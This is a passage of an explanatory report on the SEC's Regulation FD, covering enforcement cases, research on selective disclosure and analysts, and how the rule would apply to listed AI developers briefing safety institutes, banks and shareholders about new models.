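Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, reached a similar conclusion from analysts' reports. In the year after the ruling, the reports moved share prices by 0.09 percentage points a day more than in the year before. That increase is about an eighth of the 0.76% by which companies' own announcements moved prices. The increase was larger when the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management. There was no significant increase for foreign companies with shares traded in America,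 which are exempt from Regulation FD.

Neither study could observe what managers said, and the two differ on what kind of news managers shared. Trading by institutions suggests that they heard bad news, while analysts seem to have heard mostly good news. Both studies may be right, since a fund can profit by selling early, and a manager may prefer to be optimistic in private because investors can sue over public optimism that proves wrong.

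The effect of the ruling is also hard to separate from that of having fewer cases. In the four years after the dismissal, the SEC brought only two Regulation FD cases, neither of them before 2007. Ali and colleagues found that the extra private disclosure faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. Either way, managers seem to have considered the risk of getting caught as well as the text of the rule, which had not changed.

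### AT&T's phone calls and DraftKings' posts

The SEC based its case against AT&T on the disclosure of specific figures, not on an executive's tone. In March 2016 AT&T learned that smartphone sales had fallen more than expected, so its revenue would probably miss analysts' forecasts for the third quarter in a row. According to the complaint described in SEC (2022), three investor-relations executives phoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and in April AT&T reported revenue above the new, lower average forecast.

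The SEC sued in March 2021. A judge declined to rule for either side without a trial, and in December 2022 AT&T settled for $6.25 million, the largest Regulation FD penalty at that time and 25 times what Siebel had paid. Each of the three executives paid $25,000. None of the defendants admitted or denied the allegations. The SEC did not sue the analysts who took the calls, because Regulation FD binds only companies and the people who act for them.

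AT&T's documents had warned its staff that investors generally considered information about revenue and smartphone sales material. Kramer Levin's *AT&T and SEC Settle Regulation FD Enforcement Action After SDNY Denies Summary* adds that the judge credited evidence that the company's training told employees not to discuss any unpublished figures with analysts, whether material or not.

In July 2023, a public relations firm that ran the social media accounts of DraftKings' chief executive posted that the sports-betting company was still seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. DraftKings had not yet reported its results for the quarter. Its staff quickly had the posts removed, but investors who had read them still had an advantage over those who had not, and the company did not publish the information for nearly a week. Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed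 on CEO’s Social Media Accounts* (2024) explains that the SEC treated the posts as unintentional and penalised the company for failing to tell everyone else promptly. DraftKings paid $200,000.

The DraftKings settlement of September 2024 appears to be the most recent Regulation FD case. The SEC has since brought far fewer actions against public companies in general, with a 71% drop in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). SEC chair Paul Atkins has long argued that fining a company mainly hurts its shareholders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*.

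Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists accounting fraud and insider trading among the SEC's current priorities, but not selective disclosure. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, criticises the agency for putting fraud ahead of technical violations, because for decades it also enforced rules meant to prevent harm. Regulation FD is one of those rules. If managers respond to weaker enforcement as they seem to have done after 2005, private briefings may become more common again. An early recipient who trades on information from a briefing still runs a serious risk, because insider trading remains a priority.

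### Which AI developers have to comply

Microsoft and Amazon were already public companies when Regulation FD took effect. Google, now part of Alphabet, went public in 2004, Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, and Anthropic in November 2026. The rule will also cover OpenAI once it goes public. PitchBook's *Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a listing.

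As a private company, Anthropic could brief investors selectively without breaking Regulation FD, though it was still subject to fraud law. The rule also exempts most communications made in connection with a registered share offering, because other securities laws already govern those. That exemption doesn't cover private fundraising, so a listed developer that wants to raise billions privately from a business partner must publish any material information it shares or get the partner to agree to keep it confidential.

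The rule is likely to cover more of the AI news at a company whose main business is AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delayed model will cost its developer $2 billion in sales. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a conglomerate with $400 billion, which most investors might ignore, but 4% for a specialist developer with $50 billion. The conglomerate might lawfully mention the delay to an analyst, while the specialist probably could not.

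Anthropic's share structure raises the question of which shareholders count as likely to trade. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which carry almost no votes and belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Some of these partners may want early access to a model while also holding shares they could sell. Their limited voting rights do not matter, because the rule covers holders of any of a company's securities.

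The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, also holds a special class of shares, but those shares have no economic rights. The trustees are also supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic should be able to tell them bad news about a model first, because it has little reason to expect the trust to trade on it.

### Briefing a safety institute

Suppose a listed developer tells CAISI on 1 March that its next model can carry out a complete cyberattack without help, and that the company will therefore postpone the launch by three months. Either fact could move the company's share price.

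CAISI is not an enumerated person, so the developer can brief it without telling the public. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute, and usually of a nonprofit evaluator such as METR.

However, the developer has to check who will receive the information. An outside expert helping the institute might also work for a hedge fund, which would probably make him an enumerated person. An official might own the developer's shares. Federal law forbids her to trade on what she learns at work, so the developer would normally have no reason to expect her to do so, but the institute could choose somebody else.

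The developer can fix this with a confidentiality agreement that names the institute's contractors and binds them individually. It should also ask the institute to keep people with a financial interest out of the briefing.

### Giving a bank early access

Suppose the developer gives a large bank access to a model three weeks before the planned announcement, so that the bank's engineers can look for flaws in the bank's software. The banking group also includes a brokerage whose analysts recommend stocks and a fund manager that owns shares in the developer.

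The bank is probably an enumerated person, even though it asked for the model in order to protect its customers and the engineers may never speak to the analysts or fund managers. The enumerated persons include people and companies "associated" with a broker, and American securities law generally counts companies under common control as associated with each other.

The developer cannot avoid the rule by having a junior engineer set up the account, because the SEC holds senior managers responsible for selective disclosures they direct others to make.

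If the model is a small update, its existence is probably not material and the developer has no problem. If it could noticeably raise the developer's revenue, there are two good cures:

- The bank expressly agrees to confidentiality before its engineers log in. The agreement should also forbid trading, and limit access to named engineers who may not discuss the model with the group's analysts, traders or fund managers.
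- The developer announces the model on Monday and describes roughly what it can do, while continuing to restrict access. The bank must still keep quiet about anything else important that it learns, such as the launch date.

If the early access was an accident, the bank can still agree afterwards, provided nobody there has traded or passed the news on.

This example is close to real events. Morgan Stanley had Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the bank was later among the underwriters of Anthropic's share offering. Regulation FD did not apply in the spring because Anthropic was still private. A listed developer making the same arrangement today should not assume that a confidentiality agreement signed for the share offering also covers what the bank's security engineers learn from a model.

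### Telling a large shareholder about a delay

A fund manager who owns 2% of a listed AI developer has lunch with its head of investor relations and asks whether the next model will be released in January, as everyone expects. The head of investor relations replies that the model failed a safety test and will not be ready until April.

The fund manager is an enumerated person both as a professional investor and as a shareholder who can be expected to trade. The SEC lists new products among the events to review carefully, and a three-month delay to a major model would probably be material. If the head of investor relations knew it was material, the developer should have told the public at the same time. Publishing the news the next morning would limit the damage but not undo the violation.

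Before the lunch, she had three lawful choices. She could decline to discuss the launch date, announce the delay first, or ask the fund manager to agree to confidentiality. Fund managers may refuse because agreeing would prevent them from trading safely until the news came out.

If she tells the shareholder why the model is late and the company complies with Regulation FD, hospitals and rival developers will also find out about the failed safety test.

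A shareholder that supplies the developer's computers is in a different position, because it may need to know about the delay to plan its data centres. The SEC narrowed the rule in 2000 partly to protect such conversations, and the supplier may not intend to sell its shares. A confidentiality clause in the supply contract is easy to add and removes doubt about whether the rule allows the disclosure.

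### Penalties outside securities law

Outside securities law, nobody can punish a developer simply for choosing its early recipients unfairly. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the voluntary process, and a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot use the order to sue the government.

State and European laws do have penalties, but they attach to other duties.

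| Rules | Who enforces them | Largest penalty | What can lead to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None | Nothing a developer does |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | A missing report, a false statement about catastrophic risk, or failure to follow the developer's own published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Missing reports and false statements |
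| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models |

Suppose a large developer lets ten partners use a new model on 1 March and publishes its transparency report on 1 April. California could seek up to $1 million for the late report. If the developer had published on 1 March, it would owe nothing, even if it had chosen all ten partners because they were its investors. A better-qualified security company that the developer rejected would have no claim under any of these laws.

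The European penalty is by far the largest. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% penalty is $1.5 billion, or 240 times AT&T's record settlement. California's maximum penalty is less than that company's revenue for one hour, so it will deter a large developer mainly through bad publicity.

### The records an auditor would need

Both the SEC and an auditor of a staggered release have to establish who knew what, and when. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Implicit Communication and Enforcement of Corporate Disclosure Regulation* that private meetings typically leave no record of what people said, and that tone and gestures can also convey information. Access logs make the use of an AI model easier to trace, but a phone call about the model leaves no record of what was said unless somebody takes notes.

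An auditor would need at least the following records:

- **Findings:** each important test result or discovery, the version of the model involved, and when each person inside the company learned of it.
- **Judgements:** who decided whether a finding was material or dangerous, when, and on what advice.
- **Recipients:** the name of every person and supplier with access, along with any links to brokers, funds or shareholders.
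- **Selection:** who applied, who was rejected and why, and any requests from government officials.
- **Agreements:** the terms each recipient accepted and the exact time it accepted them.
- **Access:** when each recipient could use the model, with which safeguards, and what it did.
- **Conversations:** the date, attendees, slides and notes of every briefing.
- **Trading:** requests by staff and recipients for permission to trade, and the answers.
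- **Publication:** what the public heard, when and where, what the developer held back, and who approved each delay.

These records are most useful when the auditor puts them in chronological order. Suppose the bank in the earlier example left the following records.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 10:00 | Tests show that the model is far better than its predecessor | Test log |
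| Tuesday 2 March, 15:00 | The developer's lawyers conclude that this is material | Signed memo |
| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | The bank's engineers start using the model | Access log |
| Thursday 4 March, 17:00 | The bank agrees to confidentiality | Dated contract |
| Monday 22 March, 08:00 | The developer announces the model | Archived web page |

The bank had the model for 32 hours before it agreed to confidentiality. The developer would find it hard to argue that it did not know the news was material, at least if the manager who approved access had read the 2 March memo. The auditor would next ask whether the bank had already promised confidentiality orally, which would be enough under Regulation FD, and whether anyone in the group had traded during those 32 hours.

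Good records can therefore hurt the company that keeps them, as AT&T's training materials did, and this gives a developer a reason to write down as little as possible. But Motorola avoided a case because it had consulted its lawyer in good faith, and a company without records would struggle to prove it had done the same. The first Siebel case also shows why an auditor needs to know what each person knew. The chief executive knew his information was not public, and his head of investor relations knew the conference was closed. A note from one to the other might have prevented the violation.

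Recipients also have to keep records, though some leaks do not appear in them. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) describes an internal investigation into a former SEC employee and her son over confidential government information. Prosecutors declined to bring charges. The firm advises that rules for working at home should cover who can see a screen as well as who can log in.

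Developers also have to keep the records for years. The SEC sued AT&T five years after the phone calls and settled almost two years after that. On that timeline, a developer that deleted its records after three years would no longer have them when the case began.

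## Estimating what an equal-timing rule would cost

Keeping good records takes staff time and legal fees. An equal-timing rule would do much more harm if companies told nobody because they could no longer tell a few people first. Opponents of Regulation FD predicted this "chilling effect". They also expected share prices to swing more, because news would come out all at once on announcement days instead of gradually through analysts. Researchers have tested both predictions, and also whether the rule ended the advantage of favoured investors, as the SEC had hoped.

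### Two events that muddy the evidence

Comparing American companies before and after 23 October 2000 would not by itself isolate the effect of Regulation FD, because two other large changes affected the same companies at about the same time.

American exchanges were switching from fractional to decimal prices, and finished in April 2001. The smallest price step fell from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. Suppose a $20 share trades alternately at the price buyers offer and the price sellers ask, one step apart. It appears to move 0.31% with every trade when priced in sixteenths, but only 0.05% when priced in cents. Measured volatility therefore falls even though nobody has changed what they tell investors. Dealers also earned less from the narrower gap between the two prices, which may have given brokers a separate reason to stop researching small companies.

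Mohanram and Sunder, two accounting researchers, compared analysts' forecasts for the same companies from November 1999 to June 2000 and from November 2000 to June 2001. The average error rose from 4.9 cents a share to about 6.2 cents. But technology shares had been collapsing since March 2000, a recession began in March 2001, and analysts are bad at predicting sudden falls in profit. Once the researchers allowed for the unexpectedly poor earnings, they found no significant effect of Regulation FD on forecast error.

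The collapse in share prices can also make forecasting errors look larger, because researchers often divide an error by the share price to compare companies. A 5-cent error is 0.1% of a $50 share but 0.2% of a $25 share. In *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004) found that errors increased at companies of every size when divided by share price, but only at small companies when divided by book value.

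A comparison group helps if it went through the same market events but did not have to follow the rule:

> effect of the rule = change at companies it covers − change at similar companies it exempts

Regulation FD exempts foreign companies with shares traded in America. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* found that American shares became more volatile in the last quarter of 2000, while the exempt foreign shares did not. This suggests that the rule caused the increase, but the effect did not last. Heflin and Subramanyam (2002), in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, also found higher volatility that quarter than a year earlier, but doubted that the rule was responsible. Prices moved more when companies gave advance notice of their earnings and less when they reported the actual results, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The critics were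 probably wrong to expect a lasting rise in volatility across the market.

### Whether favoured analysts lost their advantage

If analysts had been passing on private guidance, their reports should have moved prices less once the guidance stopped. Gintschel and Markov (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, tested this with earnings forecasts and recommendations from the two years around the date the rule took effect. The average price movement in response to these reports, up or down, was 28% smaller afterwards.

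The fall varied with features of the broker and the company that were related to selective disclosure before the rule. A general slump or a change in price steps would not obviously produce that pattern. Ali and colleagues found that analysts' reports became more informative again after the SEC lost the Siebel case in 2005, which also fits with the rule having caused the fall.

In *Sell‐Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) tested whether analysts gave better recommendations on companies where they shared an educational link with a senior officer. Before Regulation FD, recommendations on those companies earned an extra 9.36% a year. After it, the difference was close to zero.

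In Britain, where the regulation of selective disclosure did not change, connected analysts kept a large advantage throughout. A worldwide fall in share prices therefore cannot easily explain why school ties stopped helping analysts only in the United States. The study does not show what the old classmates told each other. Some analysts may have been better at judging people they knew, but that skill should have survived the rule.

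The evidence on analysts' rankings is less clear. Mohanram and Sunder sorted analysts into four groups by their accuracy from 1997 to November 1999. Shortly before the rule, the worst group's average error was still 58% larger than the best group's. Afterwards it was only 11% larger, a gap that could be due to chance. The best analysts had more often worked for the ten largest investment banks, whose contacts with management were presumably closer. However, the second comparison came a year later and during a downturn, so some of their lead might have faded without the rule. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, by Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, found that rankings became somewhat more stable after the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the best analysts losing their lead.

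### Whether companies went silent

Most companies kept sharing information after Regulation FD. Gomes and colleagues describe a consensus among early studies that voluntary public announcements increased. One of those studies, by Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), also found no significant change in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or in how much analysts disagreed.

However, Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003) found in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* that companies disclosed more about the current quarter's earnings but not about later quarters. Unlike Heflin and his co-authors, they found that analysts disagreed more than before, and apparently had more trouble forecasting beyond the current quarter. A company loses little by publishing a figure that it will have to report in a few weeks anyway. A frank two-year forecast is much harder to fit into a press release,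 and more embarrassing if it proves wrong.

Conference calls offer another test, because a company that disliked letting the public listen could stop holding them. Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller (2004) compared companies that had restricted access to their calls before the rule with companies that already held open ones. The rule made managers less likely to continue holding calls and affected when they held them, but neither effect was large. The researchers found no evidence that companies disclosed less around the calls they did hold, and individual investors traded more. Prices also became more volatile at companies that had to open their calls. The new listeners may have misread some of what they heard, or more people may have been reacting at once.

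A chilling effect should be strongest at companies that had relied on private conversations. Wang (2007), in *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, developed a measure of private guidance to identify them. After Regulation FD, about half of these companies replaced private guidance with public guidance, and on average their investors remained about as well informed as before. The other half stopped giving guidance, and information about them became significantly worse. Companies were more likely to stop if their information would be useful to competitors, perhaps because they were willing to share it with a few analysts in confidence but not with the public.

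Half is a high proportion, but it applies only to the companies that had relied most on private guidance. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the academic literature and concluded that the rule did not seem to harm the information available about the average company, but they found a chilling effect at small and high-technology companies.

### What small companies paid

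Gomes and colleagues tried to measure that effect. They followed companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq from 1997 to 2002, grouped them by size, and estimated how each company's situation changed after the rule, allowing for changes in its market value and recent performance. The table gives their estimates for analysts' forecasts, and simple averages for how often companies announced expected earnings shortly before publishing the actual results.

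| Company size | Change in number of analysts' forecasts | Quarters with an advance earnings announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | Up 7% | Rose from 10.1% to 18.1% |
| Next 30% | Down 5% | Rose from 9.6% to 14.6% |
| Smallest half | Down 17% | No significant change |

Large companies replaced private guidance with public announcements and gained analysts. Small companies lost analysts and did not make up for the loss with more public announcements. The share of small companies' quarters with a forecast from at least one analyst fell from about 65% before the rule to about 50% after it.

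Investors who know less about a company may demand a higher return before they buy its shares. To estimate the increase, the researchers used the fact that shares in small companies tend to rise and fall together, and on average return a little more than shares in large ones. A group of shares that follows this pattern more closely should have to offer a higher return. After the rule, the sensitivity of small companies' shares to the pattern rose by 0.71, to more than double its earlier level. The average difference in return between small and large companies was 0.16% a month, so

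> extra return = 0.71 × 0.16% ≈ 0.11% a month

That is about 1.4 percentage points a year. A small company that raised $50 million would have to earn roughly $700,000 more every year to satisfy its shareholders.

Small companies that no analyst had followed even before the rule were a useful comparison group. They had no private guidance to lose, and the return that investors demanded from them did not rise significantly. A general change in conditions for small companies would presumably have affected them too. But sensitivity rose slightly less at companies that lost all their analysts (0.58) than at those that kept some (0.77), the reverse of what one would expect if the loss of analysts were the whole explanation.

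The 1.4-point estimate also depends on an unusual period, because the 0.16% is an average over six years that included a technology boom and a crash. Doubling that average would double the estimated cost. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* found that small companies' extra volatility was temporary. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

Among companies of similar size, those with more intangible assets, such as patents and software, tended to lose more analysts and face larger increases in the return that investors demanded. Gomes and colleagues argue that managers can explain a complicated business better in a long private conversation than in a public announcement. They found no additional chilling effect in industries where shareholders often sue, although critics had expected one.

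### The private meetings that survived

Regulation FD allowed private meetings with investors, as long as nobody revealed material news in them. In a 2009 survey, 97% of chief executives of listed companies still held such meetings.

*What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses a medium-sized company's complete records of more than 900 meetings between its senior managers and 340 investment institutions over six years. Institutions that met management in a given quarter tended to buy before the shares rose and sell before they fell. A one-standard-deviation increase in their buying was associated with a 4.2% higher return over the following month. In quarters when an institution had no meeting, its trades did not predict returns.

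Investors may have asked for meetings when they already had a useful insight. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at conference meetings, whose dates the investors did not choose, and found similar results. They could not rule out the possibility, and one company is a small sample.

Only hedge funds benefited; investment advisers and pension funds attended similar meetings but traded no better afterwards. If managers had been revealing a takeover or a bad quarter, nearly everyone in the room could have profited. The hedge funds were more likely to be fitting minor remarks into a mosaic, which the rule allows. Managers told the researchers that they were careful about what they disclosed and had the company's chief lawyer attend.

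There is also evidence of less innocent leaks. In *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, Campbell, Twedt and Whipple (2016) examined trading around the forms that companies file specifically to comply with Regulation FD, so they didn't have to guess which news a company considered important. Of the unusual trading in the two hours around a disclosure, 20% took place in the hour before the public could read it.

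Early trading was heavier when the news was more important. When the news was bad, prices also began to fall before the filing. Company insiders and large traders together accounted for about half of the unusual early volume. The insiders' share is not good evidence of selective disclosure, because insiders know the news without anyone tipping them off. The large traders' share is harder to explain without tips, though some may have guessed correctly.

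According to Bengtzen (2017), selected investors spend billions of dollars on private meetings with managers, through a service known as "corporate access". He blames Regulation FD's permissive design and wants the SEC to redraft it. The rule seems to have stopped many of the phone calls in which finance chiefs gave analysts figures, but investors who can afford meetings may still learn something from them.

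### The economic case for telling some investors first

Some legal scholars think the SEC was wrong to forbid those phone calls. In 2001 Zohar Goshen and Gideon Parchomovsky compared the exclusivity that selective disclosure gives an analyst to "patent or copyright protection". An inventor gets a temporary monopoly because otherwise nobody would pay for the research. On this view, a small company can offer an analyst early news for the same reason.

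Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to research a company properly, and good research gives an investor a 1% advantage on each trade (these numbers are invented). In a large company's shares, the investor can trade $20 million without moving the price and gains $200,000. In a small company's shares, the limit is $2 million, so the gain is only $20,000 and nobody does the research. If private guidance raises the advantage to 4%, the gain becomes $80,000, which is enough for an analyst to cover the small company. The analyst losses that Gomes and colleagues measured are roughly what this theory predicts.

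But the $80,000 comes from other people who trade the small company's shares, and they may pay less for the shares once they realise this. The analyst also depends on the company for his 4%, so he may hesitate to criticise it. A patent holder, by contrast, has to publish how the invention works and does not lose the patent for criticising someone.

Early trading does not always make prices more accurate. Someone who trades on a vague rumour before an announcement can trade again afterwards, because only he knows how much his earlier trades moved the price. His later trading can make the price harder for everyone else to interpret.

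Stephen Choi argued in 2002 that selective disclosure can benefit investors as a group, so a broad ban stops some useful conversations along with the harmful ones. It is hard to decide who should separate the two kinds, because managers know most about the conversations but also gain from favouring friendly analysts.

Kevin Haeberle and Todd Henderson went further in 2018 and proposed letting companies sell early access to their announcements. A company bears the cost of producing good information, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If it could charge traders for a head start, it would have a reason to produce more. The money would go to the company, and so to its shareholders, instead of to brokers who arrange meetings. Most ordinary investors trade rarely, so they would seldom be on the losing side of a trade during a short head start. The early sale of the Michigan consumer index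 supports this last point, because the surge in trading that followed was brief.

But a company that sells early access also has a reason to make the free version late or vague. Head starts also do not have to be short. Before Regulation FD, the SEC let financial news services see company press releases 15 minutes before the public. According to Rice University's business school, the services sold this early access to subscribers, and it affected trading as much as personal contact with executives did. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a professional to sell shares to somebody who has not heard the news.

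### Why AI findings are different

Nobody has run comparable studies on AI developers. There are few developers, every release is different, and a warning to a safety institute has no market price. Any conclusion about AI is therefore an inference from another industry, and the two industries differ most in the effects that publishing information can have.

Publishing a company's quarterly profit doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, so researchers studying Regulation FD can reasonably count extra public announcements as a benefit. If they counted AI developers' publications in the same way, they would record the release of a working attack method as an improvement. Researchers found that large companies announced more about their earnings after the rule, but a similar increase among AI developers would be a benefit only if they published the right things.

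When an analyst sells shares on a tip, the analyst gains roughly what the buyer loses. Early disclosure of an AI model can instead let a software company repair a flaw sooner, which hurts only attackers. A rule that delayed this repair would do harm that no study of share prices would detect.

### Evaluators and governments might hear less

Wang's results suggest that a strict equal-timing rule for AI could lead some developers to tell outsiders less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a developer gives a safety institute 40 serious test results before publishing them. A new rule then requires it to publish each result when it tells the institute. If the developer responded as the companies Wang studied did on average, it would publish 20 results and tell nobody about the other 20. If 5 of the published results also helped attackers, the rule would have done some good in 15 cases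 and some harm in 25. One of the 15 might matter more than all the others, so the count alone cannot show whether the rule was worthwhile.

This inference is fairly strong in one respect. Companies in Wang's study tended to go silent if their information was useful to competitors, and test results on an unreleased model are very useful to competitors. Silence could also last longer in AI, because a listed company that stops giving guidance still has to report earnings every quarter, whereas a developer might keep an unreleased model's results secret indefinitely.

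Developers get more from an evaluator than companies got from an analyst. An evaluator may find a dangerous fault that the developer's staff missed, and customers may trust a model more if outsiders have tested it. Some developers would probably accept earlier publication to get these benefits.

The risk also depends on whom the rule covers. Regulation FD exempts government agencies and anyone who agrees to confidentiality, so we cannot tell from its history what would happen to a developer under a rule without those exceptions. The exception in California's SB 53 for access given mainly for evaluation should prevent most of the loss.

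Developers might also publish more of what is easy to publish, as companies did with current-quarter earnings. A developer could release an upcoming model's scores on standard tests but say less about a worrying pattern that its researchers don't yet understand. Such patterns are often what an evaluator most needs to discuss, and Gomes and colleagues thought people convey this kind of information best in a long conversation. A rule that covered finished results but exempted preliminary discussions would reduce this problem, though a developer could then call an awkward result preliminary.

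### Small developers might pay more

The evidence from small listed companies gives some reason to expect that a strict rule would burden small AI developers most, but the cause would have to be different. Small companies suffered because analysts could no longer earn enough from following them. A safety institute does not earn its income from exclusive news, so it has no similar reason to stop working with a small developer when the news becomes public.

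A small developer would instead struggle with the fixed cost of compliance. If a lawyer and a security reviewer together cost $400,000 a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with $20 million and 0.0008% for one with $50 billion. Gomes and colleagues did not measure this kind of cost, so their figure of 1.4 percentage points can't be used to estimate it. Lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties, as California does with its risk summaries.

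For AI developers, the result for companies with many intangible assets may be more relevant than the result for small companies, because nearly everything valuable about an AI developer is intangible and hard to explain, whatever its size. Large developers might therefore find public announcements a poorer substitute for private conversations than large manufacturers did.

### Conversations might move out of sight

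If developers cannot brief an evaluator formally without telling everyone, some of their staff may do so informally. AI safety is a small field, and people move between developers, evaluators and government. A researcher who is worried about a model could mention it to a former colleague at a safety institute. The private meetings that continued after Regulation FD and the early trading before official filings make this plausible.

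The study of school ties suggests the opposite. Old classmates could still talk after October 2000, but their conversations stopped producing better recommendations. A rule with a credible threat of enforcement can evidently discourage some informal exchanges, at least when the people involved have careers to protect.

An informal warning about AI would also be harder to detect than a stock tip. Solomon and Soltes could see what investors did after a meeting because the investors' holdings were on record. If an official quietly tells a power company to check its software, nobody may connect the repair with the conversation. Some of these warnings would do good, but they would reach only those who happened to know the right person.

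Legislators could start collecting better evidence before adopting a stricter rule. Evaluators and safety institutes could record how many results each developer shares with them, how early, and in how much detail, and publish the totals. Comparing these with the same figures a year after the rule took effect would show whether developers had begun sharing less. A comparison group would be hard to find, because the largest developers release the same models in many countries and would probably follow the strictest rule everywhere.
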